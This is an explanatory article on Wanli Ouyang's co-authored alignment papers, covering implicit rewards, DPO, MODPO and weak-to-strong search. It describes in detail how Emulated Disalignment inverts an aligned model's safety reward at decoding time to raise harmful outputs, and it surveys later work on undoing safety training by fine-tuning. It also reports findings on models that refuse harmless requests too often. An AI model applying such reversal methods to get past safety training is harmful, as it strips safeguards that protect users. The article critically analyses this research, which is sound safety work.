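# Wanli Ouyang's alignment research at Shanghai AI Laboratory, including Emulated Disalignment

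## Wanli Ouyang, his co-authors and the idea their papers share

Wanli Ouyang (欧阳万里) researches computer vision and the use of artificial intelligence in science. In 2023 and 2024 he also co-wrote three papers on aligning language models, most of them with the same few colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Alignment here means further training that makes a model more helpful and less likely to give harmful answers.

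The three papers all build on the fact that alignment makes some answers more probable and others less. Comparing a model's probabilities before and after the training shows which answers the training favoured, and how strongly, so the comparison can be used to score answers. Developers can use these scores to align models, and one of the papers, Emulated Disalignment, argues that an attacker can use them to reverse alignment.

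### Career and present posts

Ouyang took his doctorate in electronic engineering at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and became known for his work on object detection, the task of finding and labelling each object in a picture. His staff profile at the university lists first places in the 2016 ImageNet challenge and the 2018 COCO detection challenge, two of the field's main contests. He then moved to the University of Sydney, which gave him its Vice-Chancellor's award for research. In 2021 he was one of nine people there to win a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council. He announced his move to Shanghai AI Laboratory on his personal homepage, where the newest papers date from 2022. His work on science includes FengWu, a 2023 weather model that extended skilful global forecasts beyond ten days. The China Meteorological Administration and the Hong Kong Observatory both use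 it.

Alignment is a small part of Ouyang's research. His university profile lists his interests as AI for science, computer vision, pattern recognition and machine learning, and none of its eight selected publications is about language models.

In 2026 Ouyang is vice dean of the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute (深圳河套学院), a young AI research and doctoral school about 400 metres from the Hong Kong border, and a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. 何 (2026), in *深圳河套学院创新合作大会举行 共话人工智能前沿进展！*, reported for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that he represented the institute as vice dean at a signing of research agreements that October. *Owl·AuraID 1.0* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lists him under the institute and the university, and *Video-DeepResearch* (Fang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists him under the university alone. Neither paper lists him at Shanghai AI Laboratory,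 which suggests that he has left it, though no news reports or papers from this year mention a departure.

His public remarks in 2026 are about laboratories and students. 凤凰网科技's *四位科学家WAIC共识* (2026), a report from the news site ifeng, covers a round table in July at which he presented AuraID. This system operates scientific instruments by reading their screens and pressing buttons as a person would, while a robot arm moves the samples. He said that on some tasks of adjusting an X-ray scanner, the share the AI completed alone had risen from about 33% to more than 80%. It mattered to him that scientists could spend their time on scientific judgement again. In the spring he talked about industry mentors and computing resources, according to Shenzhen Daily's *SLAI holds first-ever open day* (2026).

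General searches for Ouyang's name in Chinese and English found no statement by him on AI risk or on how governments should regulate AI. This is weak evidence that he has made none, since a narrower search might find one. His views on these matters are unknown, and the joint papers don't settle them, because a warning signed by seven people doesn't show what any one of them thinks about policy.

### Who signed which paper

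Ouyang is an author on three of this circle's five papers on alignment or safety, though people sometimes credit him with all five. The earliest, *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), presents Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), a method for training models towards several goals at once. He is one of the paper's two corresponding authors, the people who answer for it after publication. He is a middle author of Emulated Disalignment and the last author of a paper on iterative length-regularized DPO, a training method that discourages needlessly long answers. His name is not on the paper about weak-to-strong search, a method that uses small models to steer a large one, or on the survey of conversation safety, which reviews attacks on chatbots and defences against them.

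| Paper | Wanli Ouyang | Zhanhui Zhou | Chao Yang | Yu Qiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO (2023) | corresponding author | joint first author | corresponding author | last author |
| Emulated Disalignment (2024) | middle author | author | author | author |
| Iterative length-regularized DPO (2024) | last author | author | author | not an author |
| Weak-to-strong search (2024) | not an author | author | author | author |
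| Conversation-safety survey (2024) | not an author | author | author | author |

Zhanhui Zhou and Chao Yang are on all five papers, and Yu Qiao is on four. On MODPO, all three list Shanghai AI Laboratory as their only affiliation, while Ouyang also lists the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Yang and Ouyang are the corresponding authors, and Qiao is listed last, a position that in this field usually goes to a senior researcher. The paper gives no job titles for Yang or Qiao, so their rank at the laboratory is unclear from it. If the five papers form a research programme, the author lists suggest that Zhou and Yang carried it from one paper to the next. Ouyang seems more like a senior collaborator on part of it.

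### Reward and reinforcement learning from human feedback

For any prompt x, a language model gives each possible answer y a probability, written π(y|x). The model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

A *pretrained model* is a language model before safety alignment. In the narrow sense, it has only learned to continue text, but Emulated Disalignment also uses the term for models that have learned to follow instructions but have had no safety training. An *aligned model* is the same model after further training to be helpful and avoid harmful answers.

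That further training needs some measure of what a good answer is. A *reward* is a number r(x,y) that scores how good answer y is as a reply to prompt x. People are poor at assigning such numbers directly and much better at choosing between two answers, so developers collect choices and infer the numbers from them. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person choosing y₁ over y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

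P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With a gap of zero, the two answers are equally likely to be chosen. With a gap of 1, the better answer is chosen about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns this into a training procedure with two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that outputs r(x,y), by adjusting it until the choices that people made are as probable as possible under the formula above. They then let the language model write answers, score these with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. (The best-known paper on the method has an Ouyang as its first author. This is Long Ouyang, then at OpenAI, who is a different person.)

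The second stage needs a brake. A reward model is only an estimate from a limited set of comparisons, and a language model under strong pressure to score well will drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. The full objective is to make the average of this quantity as large as possible, over answers that the model itself produces:

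r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_untuned(y|x) )

Here π_untuned is the model at the start of this stage and log is the natural logarithm. The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to its starting point, even when moving further would earn more reward. Zhou and colleagues say the penalty keeps the answers diverse and prevents the over-optimization of reward that makes them worse.

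### The implicit reward

Reinforcement learning reaches this objective by trial and error, at some cost in computing and stability. But the objective also has an exact solution on paper:

π_tuned(y|x) = π_untuned(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best model, π_tuned, multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_untuned(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) over every possible answer to the prompt, makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Any candidate model π has an average score on the prompt equal to β log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π_tuned. The first term is the same for every candidate. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π_tuned are identical, so π_tuned has a higher average score than any other model.

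The useful step is to run the formula backwards. Take logarithms of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π_tuned(y|x) / π_untuned(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

This is the *implicit reward*. The formula recovers an answer's score from its probabilities under the model before and after training, without using a reward model.

One obstacle is left. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^450 answers that are 100 tokens long. Fortunately Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer. For two answers to the same prompt the term β log Z(x) is therefore the same number in both rewards, and subtraction removes it:

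r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log( π_tuned(y₁|x) / π_untuned(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_tuned(y₂|x) / π_untuned(y₂|x) )

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so log ratios are enough to compare responses to the same prompt. However, log ratios from different prompts are not on a common scale, because each prompt has its own Z.

Suppose that β = 1 and that training raises the probability of one answer from 0.02 to 0.08 and lowers that of another answer to the same prompt from 0.05 to 0.01. The ratios are 4 and 0.2, and their logarithms are +1.39 and −1.61. The implicit reward of the first answer is higher by 1.39 + 1.61 = 3.0, so a judge who followed the Bradley–Terry formula would choose it about 95% of the time. If log Z(x) were 0.5, the rewards would be 1.89 and −1.11, and the gap would still be 3.0.

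The implicit reward measures how much training changed an answer's probability, not the probability itself. An answer can be common after training simply because it was common in ordinary text. For example, a third answer might have a probability of 0.30 both before and after training. The tuned model would give it far more often than the first answer, but its log ratio would be zero, 1.39 below the first answer's.

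*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this algebra directly. It puts the implicit reward into the formula for human choices and adjusts the language model to make the choices in the data probable. For each pair of answers, the loss to minimize is −log σ of the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers. At the start the tuned and untuned models are the same, so every log ratio is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Once the probabilities have moved as in the example, the loss on that pair has fallen to 0.05. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and the model does not have to write new answers during training.

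This loss depends only on the gap, so it can improve even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer's probability had fallen from 0.02 to 0.01 and the other's from 0.05 to 0.00125, the gap would again be 3.0 and the loss would be the same.

So far the formula has assumed a tuned model that solves the objective exactly. Real training stops short of that, and many aligned models are trained with a mixture of methods. Even then, the log ratio gives a reward for which the tuned model is optimal, as long as the two models can produce the same answers. If the reward is defined as β times the log ratio, Z(x) becomes the sum of the tuned model's probabilities, which is 1, and the tuned model is the exact optimum for that reward. Not knowing β does little harm, since a different value scales all the gaps between rewards without changing the order of the answers.

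But the mathematics does not guarantee that this reward matches what the human judges had in mind. If training taught the model to write longer answers, or to refuse harmless questions, the log ratio will reward length and refusal too. Experiments are needed to measure how closely the implicit reward of a real aligned model follows helpfulness or safety, and anyone who can obtain answer probabilities from both versions of a model can run them.

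## Using the implicit reward to align models

DPO learns one reward from one set of comparisons. When the annotators have different preferences, that reward is an average of them. Suppose half of the annotators prefer answer A to answer B by a reward gap of 3, and the other half prefer B by the same gap. Their choices split evenly, so the fitted gap is zero and the trained model suits neither half. If one group is larger, the model follows its preferences over the minority's.

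Zhou and colleagues designed MODPO for this problem. It trains a family of models with different priorities, so each group of users can pick the one that suits them.

### MODPO's loss

The method needs separate judgements of each quality. In BeaverTails, the dataset for the safety experiments, people recorded which of two answers was more helpful and, as a separate question, which was less harmful. This gives two rewards, r_help for helpfulness and r_safe for harmlessness, and MODPO adds them up:

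R(x,y) = w · r_help(x,y) + (1 − w) · r_safe(x,y)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much helpfulness counts. Each value of w has its own best model, and together these models should form a *Pareto front*, a set in which no model can gain on one objective without losing on another.

Developers were already using this sum in multi-objective RLHF, which fits a reward model for each quality and then runs reinforcement learning, the most compute-intensive and least stable part of RLHF, once for every value of w. MODPO has the same optimum in theory but needs no reinforcement learning.

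It starts with a reward model for harmlessness, which developers train once and reuse for every w. In the safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues used an implicit reward as this model, which they obtained by running DPO on the harmlessness comparisons. The same run produced the model for w = 0.

The helpfulness comparisons then train the final model. Its implicit reward should equal the combined reward R, so r_help is what remains after subtracting the harmlessness part:

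r_help(x,y) = [ β log( π(y|x) / π_untuned(y|x) ) − (1 − w) · r_safe(x,y) + β log Z(x) ] / w

Here π is the model in training, π_untuned is its frozen starting point and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula removes Z(x), as it did for DPO. For a pair in which judges found y⁺ more helpful than y⁻, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( [ β · g − (1 − w) · m ] / w )

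The log-ratio gap g is the log ratio of y⁺ minus that of y⁻. The harmlessness gap m is the harmlessness score of y⁺ minus that of y⁻. The term (1 − w) · m / w is the *margin*. When w = 1, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

With β = 0.1, w = 0.5 and a log-ratio gap of 5, the number inside σ is 0.1 × 5 / 0.5 = 1 if the two answers are equally harmless, and the loss is 0.31. If the more helpful answer scores 2 lower on harmlessness, the number rises to 3 and the loss falls to 0.05, so training barely pushes the model towards that answer. If it scores 2 higher, the number is −1, the loss is 1.31, and the push is about 15 times as strong as when it scores 2 lower.

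When a judge chooses the more harmful answer, training pushes the model towards it. But if the true helpfulness gap is 1, about 27% of judges choose the safer answer, and each of those choices pushes the model the other way about 20 times as hard. Over many similar pairs, the net effect is to lower the log-ratio gap from 5 to −5, so training as a whole favours the safer answer.

### What the experiments found

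Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on models with 7 billion parameters, small even for 2023. The safety experiments used six values of w and 10,000 BeaverTails examples, all with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one version, two published reward models relabelled the data and later scored the results, so the target was known. MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF. Its models were generally more helpful, while RLHF's were slightly more harmless, perhaps because reinforcement learning easily leads models to refuse, which is harmless. MODPO also beat two simpler uses of DPO: averaging the weights of a helpful model and a harmless one, and training on both sets of comparisons at once.

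In the other version, the models learned from the original human labels. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, and MODPO again had the better Pareto front.

The second task was long-form question answering from Wikipedia passages. Here the margin rewarded relevance, factual accuracy or completeness, and in the comparisons people chose the answer they preferred overall. MODPO did better than RLHF in all three combinations.

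It also needed much less compute. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours for safety and 9.4 for question answering, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 for multi-objective RLHF. The difference is especially important because producing a Pareto front requires training a new model for every weighting of the objectives.

The question-answering scores are weaker evidence than the safety scores because the reward models that guided the training also graded the results. The test therefore measured how well each method raised a score, not whether the answers were better. When factual accuracy or completeness had a high weight, some models learned to copy passages from the source text, which avoids errors and omissions but isn't really what a person asking a question wants.

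### Do preferences add up?

A weighted sum trades helpfulness against harmlessness at a fixed rate. With w = 0.5, a point of helpfulness always offsets a lost point of harmlessness, whether the answer is slightly rude or explains how to make a poison. Zhou and colleagues concede that real preferences may not combine this way. Many people would rather set a minimum for safety and then maximize helpfulness.

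Weighted sums can also favour extremes. If three answers score 10 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 10 on helpfulness and harmlessness, no weighting ranks the second answer first, because its total is always 4 and the better of the other two always reaches at least 5. Most users may still prefer the second answer.

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduce MOPO, which maximizes one primary objective while keeping every secondary objective above a lower bound, instead of setting an exchange rate between objectives. Because estimates from limited data can be too high, MOPO applies the bound to a deliberately low estimate of each secondary objective. Reward models produced all the scores in the experiments. In a test with three objectives, MOPO scored 0.39 on helpfulness, 0.22 on humour and 0.17 on harmlessness, while MODPO scored 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08.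 With two objectives, MOPO beat MODPO on all five models tested, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs.

The two methods are more similar than they look, because MOPO's exact solution also combines the objectives in a weighted sum. The algorithm raises the weight on a secondary objective until the model meets the floor, so users no longer have to work out what "60% helpful, 40% safe" would mean. The floor applies to an average over prompts, so a model could meet it with thousands of harmless answers and a few very dangerous ones. MOPO therefore doesn't provide the strict minimum that many people have in mind for safety.

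### Automatic judges and needless refusals

No people evaluated MODPO's answers, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation. The choice of prompts also weakens the evaluation. When every prompt is meant to provoke harm, a model that refuses far too often can look merely careful. Detecting excessive refusal requires harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

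Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, ran tests of that kind on eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. DPO and its variant SafeDPO gave the fewest unsafe answers, but they refused more harmless requests and their other answers got worse. SafeDPO adds a fixed margin to the loss when the preferred answer is safe and the other is not, in the same place as MODPO's variable margin. The comparison did not include MODPO. I expect it to over-refuse somewhat at low values of w, but its helpfulness data may offset this at higher ones.

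Their own method, Suan, gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly and keeps the probabilities of both answers close to their starting values. It came close to DPO on harmlessness, with fewer needless refusals and better answers, although a language model again judged answer quality.

### Answer length as another objective

DPO also tends to make answers longer, and repeated rounds make this worse. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) includes length in MODPO's margin. In each round after the first, the current model writes two answers to every prompt, a reward model picks the better one, and DPO trains on these preferences with a length penalty of 0.02 per token. A preferred answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one therefore adds 2 to the number inside σ, as much as the lost harmlessness did in the example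 above.

After three rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had raised its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Preview from 17.7% to 50.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 prompts, and a statistical correction removes the advantage of long answers. Without the length penalty, the win rate was 45.5% and the answers were almost three times as long as GPT-4's. As the win rate rose to 50.5%, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72.0% to 65.8%. The win rate was striking for so small a model in 2024 but is now mainly of historical interest, and it showed parity with GPT-4 only as judged by a GPT-4 model.

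### Weak-to-strong search

The implicit reward can also improve a model without changing its weights. In *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024), Zhanhui Zhou, Zhixuan Liu, Jie Liu, Zhichen Dong, Chao Yang and Yu Qiao use the log ratio between a small tuned model and its untuned version to guide a large frozen model as it writes.

An ordinary reward model scores only finished answers, but the log ratio is a sum over tokens, so it can also score a half-written one. If the small pair solves the KL-penalized objective exactly, this partial score also tracks how much the text so far has raised or lowered the expected final reward.

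The search keeps several partial answers at a time, for example four. The large model generates four five-token continuations of each, and the two small models score all 16 candidates. The search keeps the best four and repeats these steps until the answers are complete, then outputs the one with the highest score.

The large model writes every chunk of text, so the answer stays close to what that model might have written anyway, which serves the same purpose as the KL penalty. The method needs only the large model's text, not its probabilities, so it works on models behind a paid interface and on models that split text into different tokens than the small models do. An earlier method, emulated fine-tuning, adds the small pair's log ratio directly to the large model's token scores, so it requires a shared vocabulary.

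In a summarization test, a pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each guided models of up to 8 billion, which worked nearly as well as tuning the large models directly. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the guides were ready-made pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Guidance from one pair, Zephyr, raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. The tuned small models won only about 10% of comparisons themselves, so the guided models did better than either the strong or the weak model alone, though all these systems are now old.

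This probably works because choosing a good response is easier than writing one. The large model supplies good candidates, and the small pair only has to rank them slightly better than chance. The result is modest evidence that weak supervisors can guide stronger systems. The gains were about 4 percentage points, and the tasks were matters of style and preference. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the method helps on tasks with right and wrong answers, where a weak supervisor is most likely to be fooled. The judging may also be confounded, because Zephyr's developers trained it on comparisons rated by GPT-4, and a GPT-4 model judged the benchmark. The search may therefore partly have passed GPT-4's preferences on to the other models.

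### Later work on decoding

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) applies the log ratio to the tuned model's own output. Ordinary generation can still favour an answer merely because it was common before DPO training. At each step, the method picks the token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor, among tokens at least a tenth as probable as the top one. Without that filter, the text usually becomes incoherent, because the ratio is unreliable for tokens that are unlikely under both models. Weak-to-strong search gets similar protection by sampling from the large model.

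The method beat ordinary decoding from the same DPO model in 75.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons on OLMo-2-13B, an open model. Another test supported the idea behind all these papers, that the useful signal comes from comparing a model with its own untuned version. When the researchers replaced the untuned version of an 8-billion-parameter model with an unrelated smaller model, the reward score fell from 19.3 to 13.1 or less.

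In this study, forty raters also made 502 judgements of answers from a model with 3 billion parameters, and they preferred the new method to each of the four alternatives. They chose it over ordinary decoding from the DPO model 58.7% of the time, while a GPT-4 judge, on a different sample of answers, chose it 76% of the time. For the other three alternatives, the two figures were within about 5 percentage points of each other. Automatic judges correctly identified the better method here, but they could be far off on how much better it was.

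Results were mixed for models trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to PPO not preserving the probability gap that their method exploits. The log ratio may therefore reflect what a model learned from RLHF less accurately than what it learned from DPO.

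## Emulated Disalignment and the claim that safety training can be reversed

Weak-to-strong search uses the difference between a tuned model and its untuned version to steer text towards better answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, use the same kind of difference to steer text towards harmful ones. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The difference between an aligned model and its pretrained version encodes a safety reward, which is high for safe answers and low for harmful ones.
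2. A model that minimizes this reward would be harmful.
3. An attacker can approximate that model without any training, by combining the outputs of the two existing models.
4. Stronger alignment can therefore create more potential for harm.

The last step of the paper's argument is the claim in its subtitle that safety alignment "may backfire". The evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence for the premises, which is fairly good, at least for small models from 2023.

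### Whether the difference measures safety

The implicit reward exactly matches the developers' reward only at the ideal optimum, so experiments must test whether it tracks safety. Two of the four aligned models in the main test had no explicit safety reward to recover. Vicuna learned to imitate ChatGPT, and Mistral-7B-Instruct relies on written instructions to reinforce its safety.

Zhou and colleagues therefore checked the reward on pairs of answers to harmful questions, where people had marked which answer they preferred. In all four model families, the preferred answers tended to get higher rewards. This supports the premise, but the published chart covers only the lowest 15% of scores. It shows that harmful answers dominate the very low scores, but not how often the reward ranks a pair correctly. The "safe" label is also relative, since the better of two bad answers counts as safe.

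### What a model that minimizes the reward would do

Alignment makes a model less likely to comply with dangerous requests, so a model that minimizes the reward should comply with them. But alignment also makes gibberish less likely, so gibberish gets a low reward too. Minimizing the reward therefore leads to compliance only if something keeps the text sensible, which the KL penalty is meant to do.

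As the researchers reversed alignment more strongly, with less of this restraint, the rate of harmful answers rose at first. It then fell because the answers became repetitive or meaningless, which is the over-optimization familiar from RLHF.

The effect on harmless requests should be milder. Alignment makes answers to these requests more helpful, so minimizing the reward should mostly make the answers less helpful.

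Zhou and colleagues also tested the premise directly by training models to minimize a safety reward. Stronger training against the reward produced more harmful models.

### Reversal without training

Like the ordinary alignment objective, the minimization problem has an exact solution, but that solution gives probabilities for whole answers. Emulated disalignment approximates it by applying it to each token separately. The theoretical limit on the resulting error is loose, so the quality of the approximation has to be tested experimentally.

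The main test used four families of models with 7 billion parameters: Llama-1, Llama-2, Mistral and Alpaca. The queries came from three datasets, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless queries from each. Two automatic classifiers scored the answers, OpenAI's moderation tool from the answer alone and Llama Guard from the question and answer together. These combinations gave 48 comparisons, and emulated disalignment had the highest rate of harmful answers in 43 of them.

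The paper compares Emulated Disalignment with three baselines. Two are the pretrained model and the aligned model, each instructed to be harmful. The third is a control that uses no aligned model and instead contrasts the pretrained model's outputs under a harmful instruction with its outputs under a harmless one. The table gives the average harmful rates.

| Family | Aligned model told to be harmful | Pretrained model told to be harmful | Control without an aligned model | Emulated disalignment |
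|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama-2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

According to the abstract, the method "doubles" the harmfulness of pretrained models, and the introduction cites a summary chart for this claim. The averages in the table support a slightly smaller figure, with the mean rate across the four families rising from 20.9% to 38.4%, a factor of 1.8. The individual increases range from a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and only Alpaca's rate more than doubled.

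The aligned model accounts for only about half of that increase. The control, which had no aligned model, averaged 29.7%, so adding the aligned model contributed about 9 percentage points. Its share of the increase was nearly all for Mistral but about a third for Alpaca.

Most of the increase also came from harmless queries. The mean harmful rate rose from 9% to 30% on these, and from 33% to 47%, or 1.4 times, on harmful queries. Zhou and colleagues explain that the harmful instruction can lead the model to open with something harmful even when the question is innocent, and the rest of the answer then follows from that opening. The smaller increase is the one that matters to an attacker who wants help with a harmful task. All five comparisons that the method lost were on harmful queries judged by OpenAI's tool, and the control ranked first in four of them.

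### Whether stronger alignment backfires

To test the backfire claim, Zhou and colleagues aligned one base model to seven different strengths with DPO, using human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. They then reversed each model's alignment without further training and scored the answers for safety.

The claim held over most of the range, with safer aligned models becoming more harmful when reversed. Emulated disalignment also produced more harmful answers than models trained directly for harm, although it is meant only to approximate them. At the highest strengths of safety training, however, the reversed models gave short answers with little room for harm, and the directly trained models were much more harmful. A weaker reversal still worked at those strengths.

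This is evidence of backfiring, but the test's design makes the claim easier to support in two ways. DPO builds the safety reward into the log ratio, whereas many released models are trained with a mixture of methods. The reward model used for scoring also learned from the same human comparisons as the aligned models. Part of the result is therefore that reversing a reward lowers that reward.

A more basic problem with the conclusion is that, in the ideal theory, doubling the strength of alignment has exactly the same effect on the reversed model as doubling the strength of the reversal. An attacker can choose the strength of the reversal, so stronger alignment gives them no advantage unless it also makes the reward more accurate, for example by teaching the model to recognize more kinds of harm. That is plausible, but the experiment varied how hard the models trained on one set of comparisons,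 not how much there was to learn from them.

A test with mixed pairs was also inconclusive. Three of the families share a vocabulary, so the researchers could pair the pretrained model of one with the aligned model of another. Llama-2-chat, whose developers optimized it explicitly for safety, produced slightly higher harmful rates than Vicuna with all three pretrained models. Beaver, whose safety training also used RLHF, did better than Vicuna with Alpaca, Beaver's own pretrained model, but clearly worse with the other two.

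### What an attacker gains

The method needs the full output probabilities of both models, which must share a vocabulary. In practice, this limits it to open-weight models whose developers have released both versions, which is why Zhou and colleagues question open release. They do not settle whether the attack could work on commercial services that show the probabilities of only a few tokens.

Anyone who can run the attack also has the pretrained model, which has no safety training to remove. The attack should therefore be judged by how much it adds to what that model will already do. The aligned models resisted a plain instruction to be harmful, with harmful rates of 2% to 11%, but an attacker with the pretrained model can ignore them. In the three families where the researchers tried it, better prompting made the pretrained model as harmful as the basic attack, although it also made the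 attack stronger.

A harmful rate is also a poor measure of real-world harm. The classifiers flag insults and hateful remarks as well as advice on committing crimes, and they do not check whether the advice would work. A reversed model could therefore produce more offensive text without being more useful to a criminal. The experiments show that the method changes what small models write, but its effect on real-world harm is unknown.

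### How deep safety training goes

Later studies mostly support a weaker claim, that safety training is shallow and easy to undo. Undoing it gives an attacker the equivalent of the pretrained model. The claim that safety training backfires also requires the attack's output to be more harmful than the pretrained model's, and to become more harmful as safety training increases.

Safety training is thin partly because the standard methods often change little beyond the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi and colleagues showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces this to the training signal, which is concentrated at the start of an answer and then fades, so later positions keep the pretrained model's behavior. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026)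 adds that a model that has begun to refuse tends to keep refusing, so training can succeed by changing only the opening.

If alignment is this shallow, most of the implicit reward comes from an answer's opening words, so there is little to reverse in the rest of the answer. Deeper alignment would leave more to reverse. The backfire claim is therefore in tension with a common goal of safety research, because the training that best resists other attacks might be the most useful to an attacker who reverses it.

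*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes one form of deeper training, a staged method that suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO. Between the 20th and the 100th token, mean suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also became more resistant to attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer. Reversing these models and comparing them with the DPO versions would be a good test of the backfire claim.

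Safety measures during pretraining might be harder still to reverse, but the evidence for this has weakened. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines models pretrained on data filtered to remove harmful material. Under a fine-tuning attack, a filtered model took 150 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the attacker's data, and an unfiltered one took 125. Rescaling the unfiltered model's parameters increased this to 225 updates, so the apparent resistance may have little to do with what the model had learned. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls deep alignment an open challenge.

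### Whether models spring back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the closest later support for the backfire claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call models elastic because a little further training tends to return them to their pretrained behaviour. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing its training data. Training on new data worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

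In the main experiment, a model with 2 billion parameters and one with 7 billion were trained first on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Safety also fell more steeply at first in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

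The backfire claim predicts that ordering, though Ji and colleagues produced it by training on new harmful data instead of reversing an existing reward. Their result goes further than their theory, which predicts only a return to the pretrained state.

A later experiment did not show the same ordering. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) gave models different amounts of safety training and then trained them on unsafe answers. The models quickly fell back to about their original level of safety, however long the safety training had lasted.

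Their theory splits each change in safety into a push from the new data and a rebound that depends on the model's current state. In the simplest case, the rebound is proportional to:

−p · A + (1 − p) · B

Here p is the chance that the model's answer will be safe. A measures how concentrated the next-token probabilities are when the answer is going to be safe, and B does the same for unsafe answers. Each is a sum of squared probabilities, so it equals 1 if a single token has all the probability. If the total is negative, the model becomes more likely to answer unsafely.

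If A and B are both 0.1, the rebound is −0.08 when 90% of answers are safe and +0.08 when only 10% are. Harmful training is therefore as easy to undo as safety training, as the experiments also showed. If the model has learned to refuse with one stock phrase, A might be 0.5, and the rebound at 90% safe answers grows to −0.44. Consistent with this, models trained on narrow, repetitive safety data lost their safety faster. The formula implies that a safer model is pulled back more strongly, but in the experiments the model returned to its starting point, which shows elasticity without backfiring.

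Models that refuse equally often can still differ in how easily they relapse. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took pairs of small models, trained one of each pair on harmful answers, and then gave both the same safety training. Both then refused almost every harmful request, but the models with the harmful history relapsed faster when they were exposed to harmful examples again. Their internal states also contained slightly more concepts related to the harmful goals. The relapse depended on what the models had learned before the safety training, while the backfire claim concerns how strong that training was.

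Some evidence points against a general backfire effect. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice. When a model learned only from its own answers, its earlier safety training limited how harmful it became, because a model that rarely gives harmful advice has little of it to reinforce. Training on answers from other sources bypassed this protection. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked the safeguards of open-weight models and found no consistent effect of post-training. After the attacks, post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their pretrained versions, while post-trained Llama 3 models were slightly more harmful.

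## Layers of defence and the release of open weights

Safety training is one of several protections that can keep a chatbot from giving a harmful answer. If someone reverses it, the danger depends on which protections remain, and that depends mostly on who runs the model.

### Three layers of defence

*Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on chatbots and defences against them. The attacks use plain harmful requests, reusable prompt templates, prompts that a second model rewrites for each request, or further training that makes the model less safe.

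The survey arranges the defences in three layers. The innermost is safety alignment, which changes the model itself. The survey lists MODPO in this layer as a way to train for safety together with other goals.

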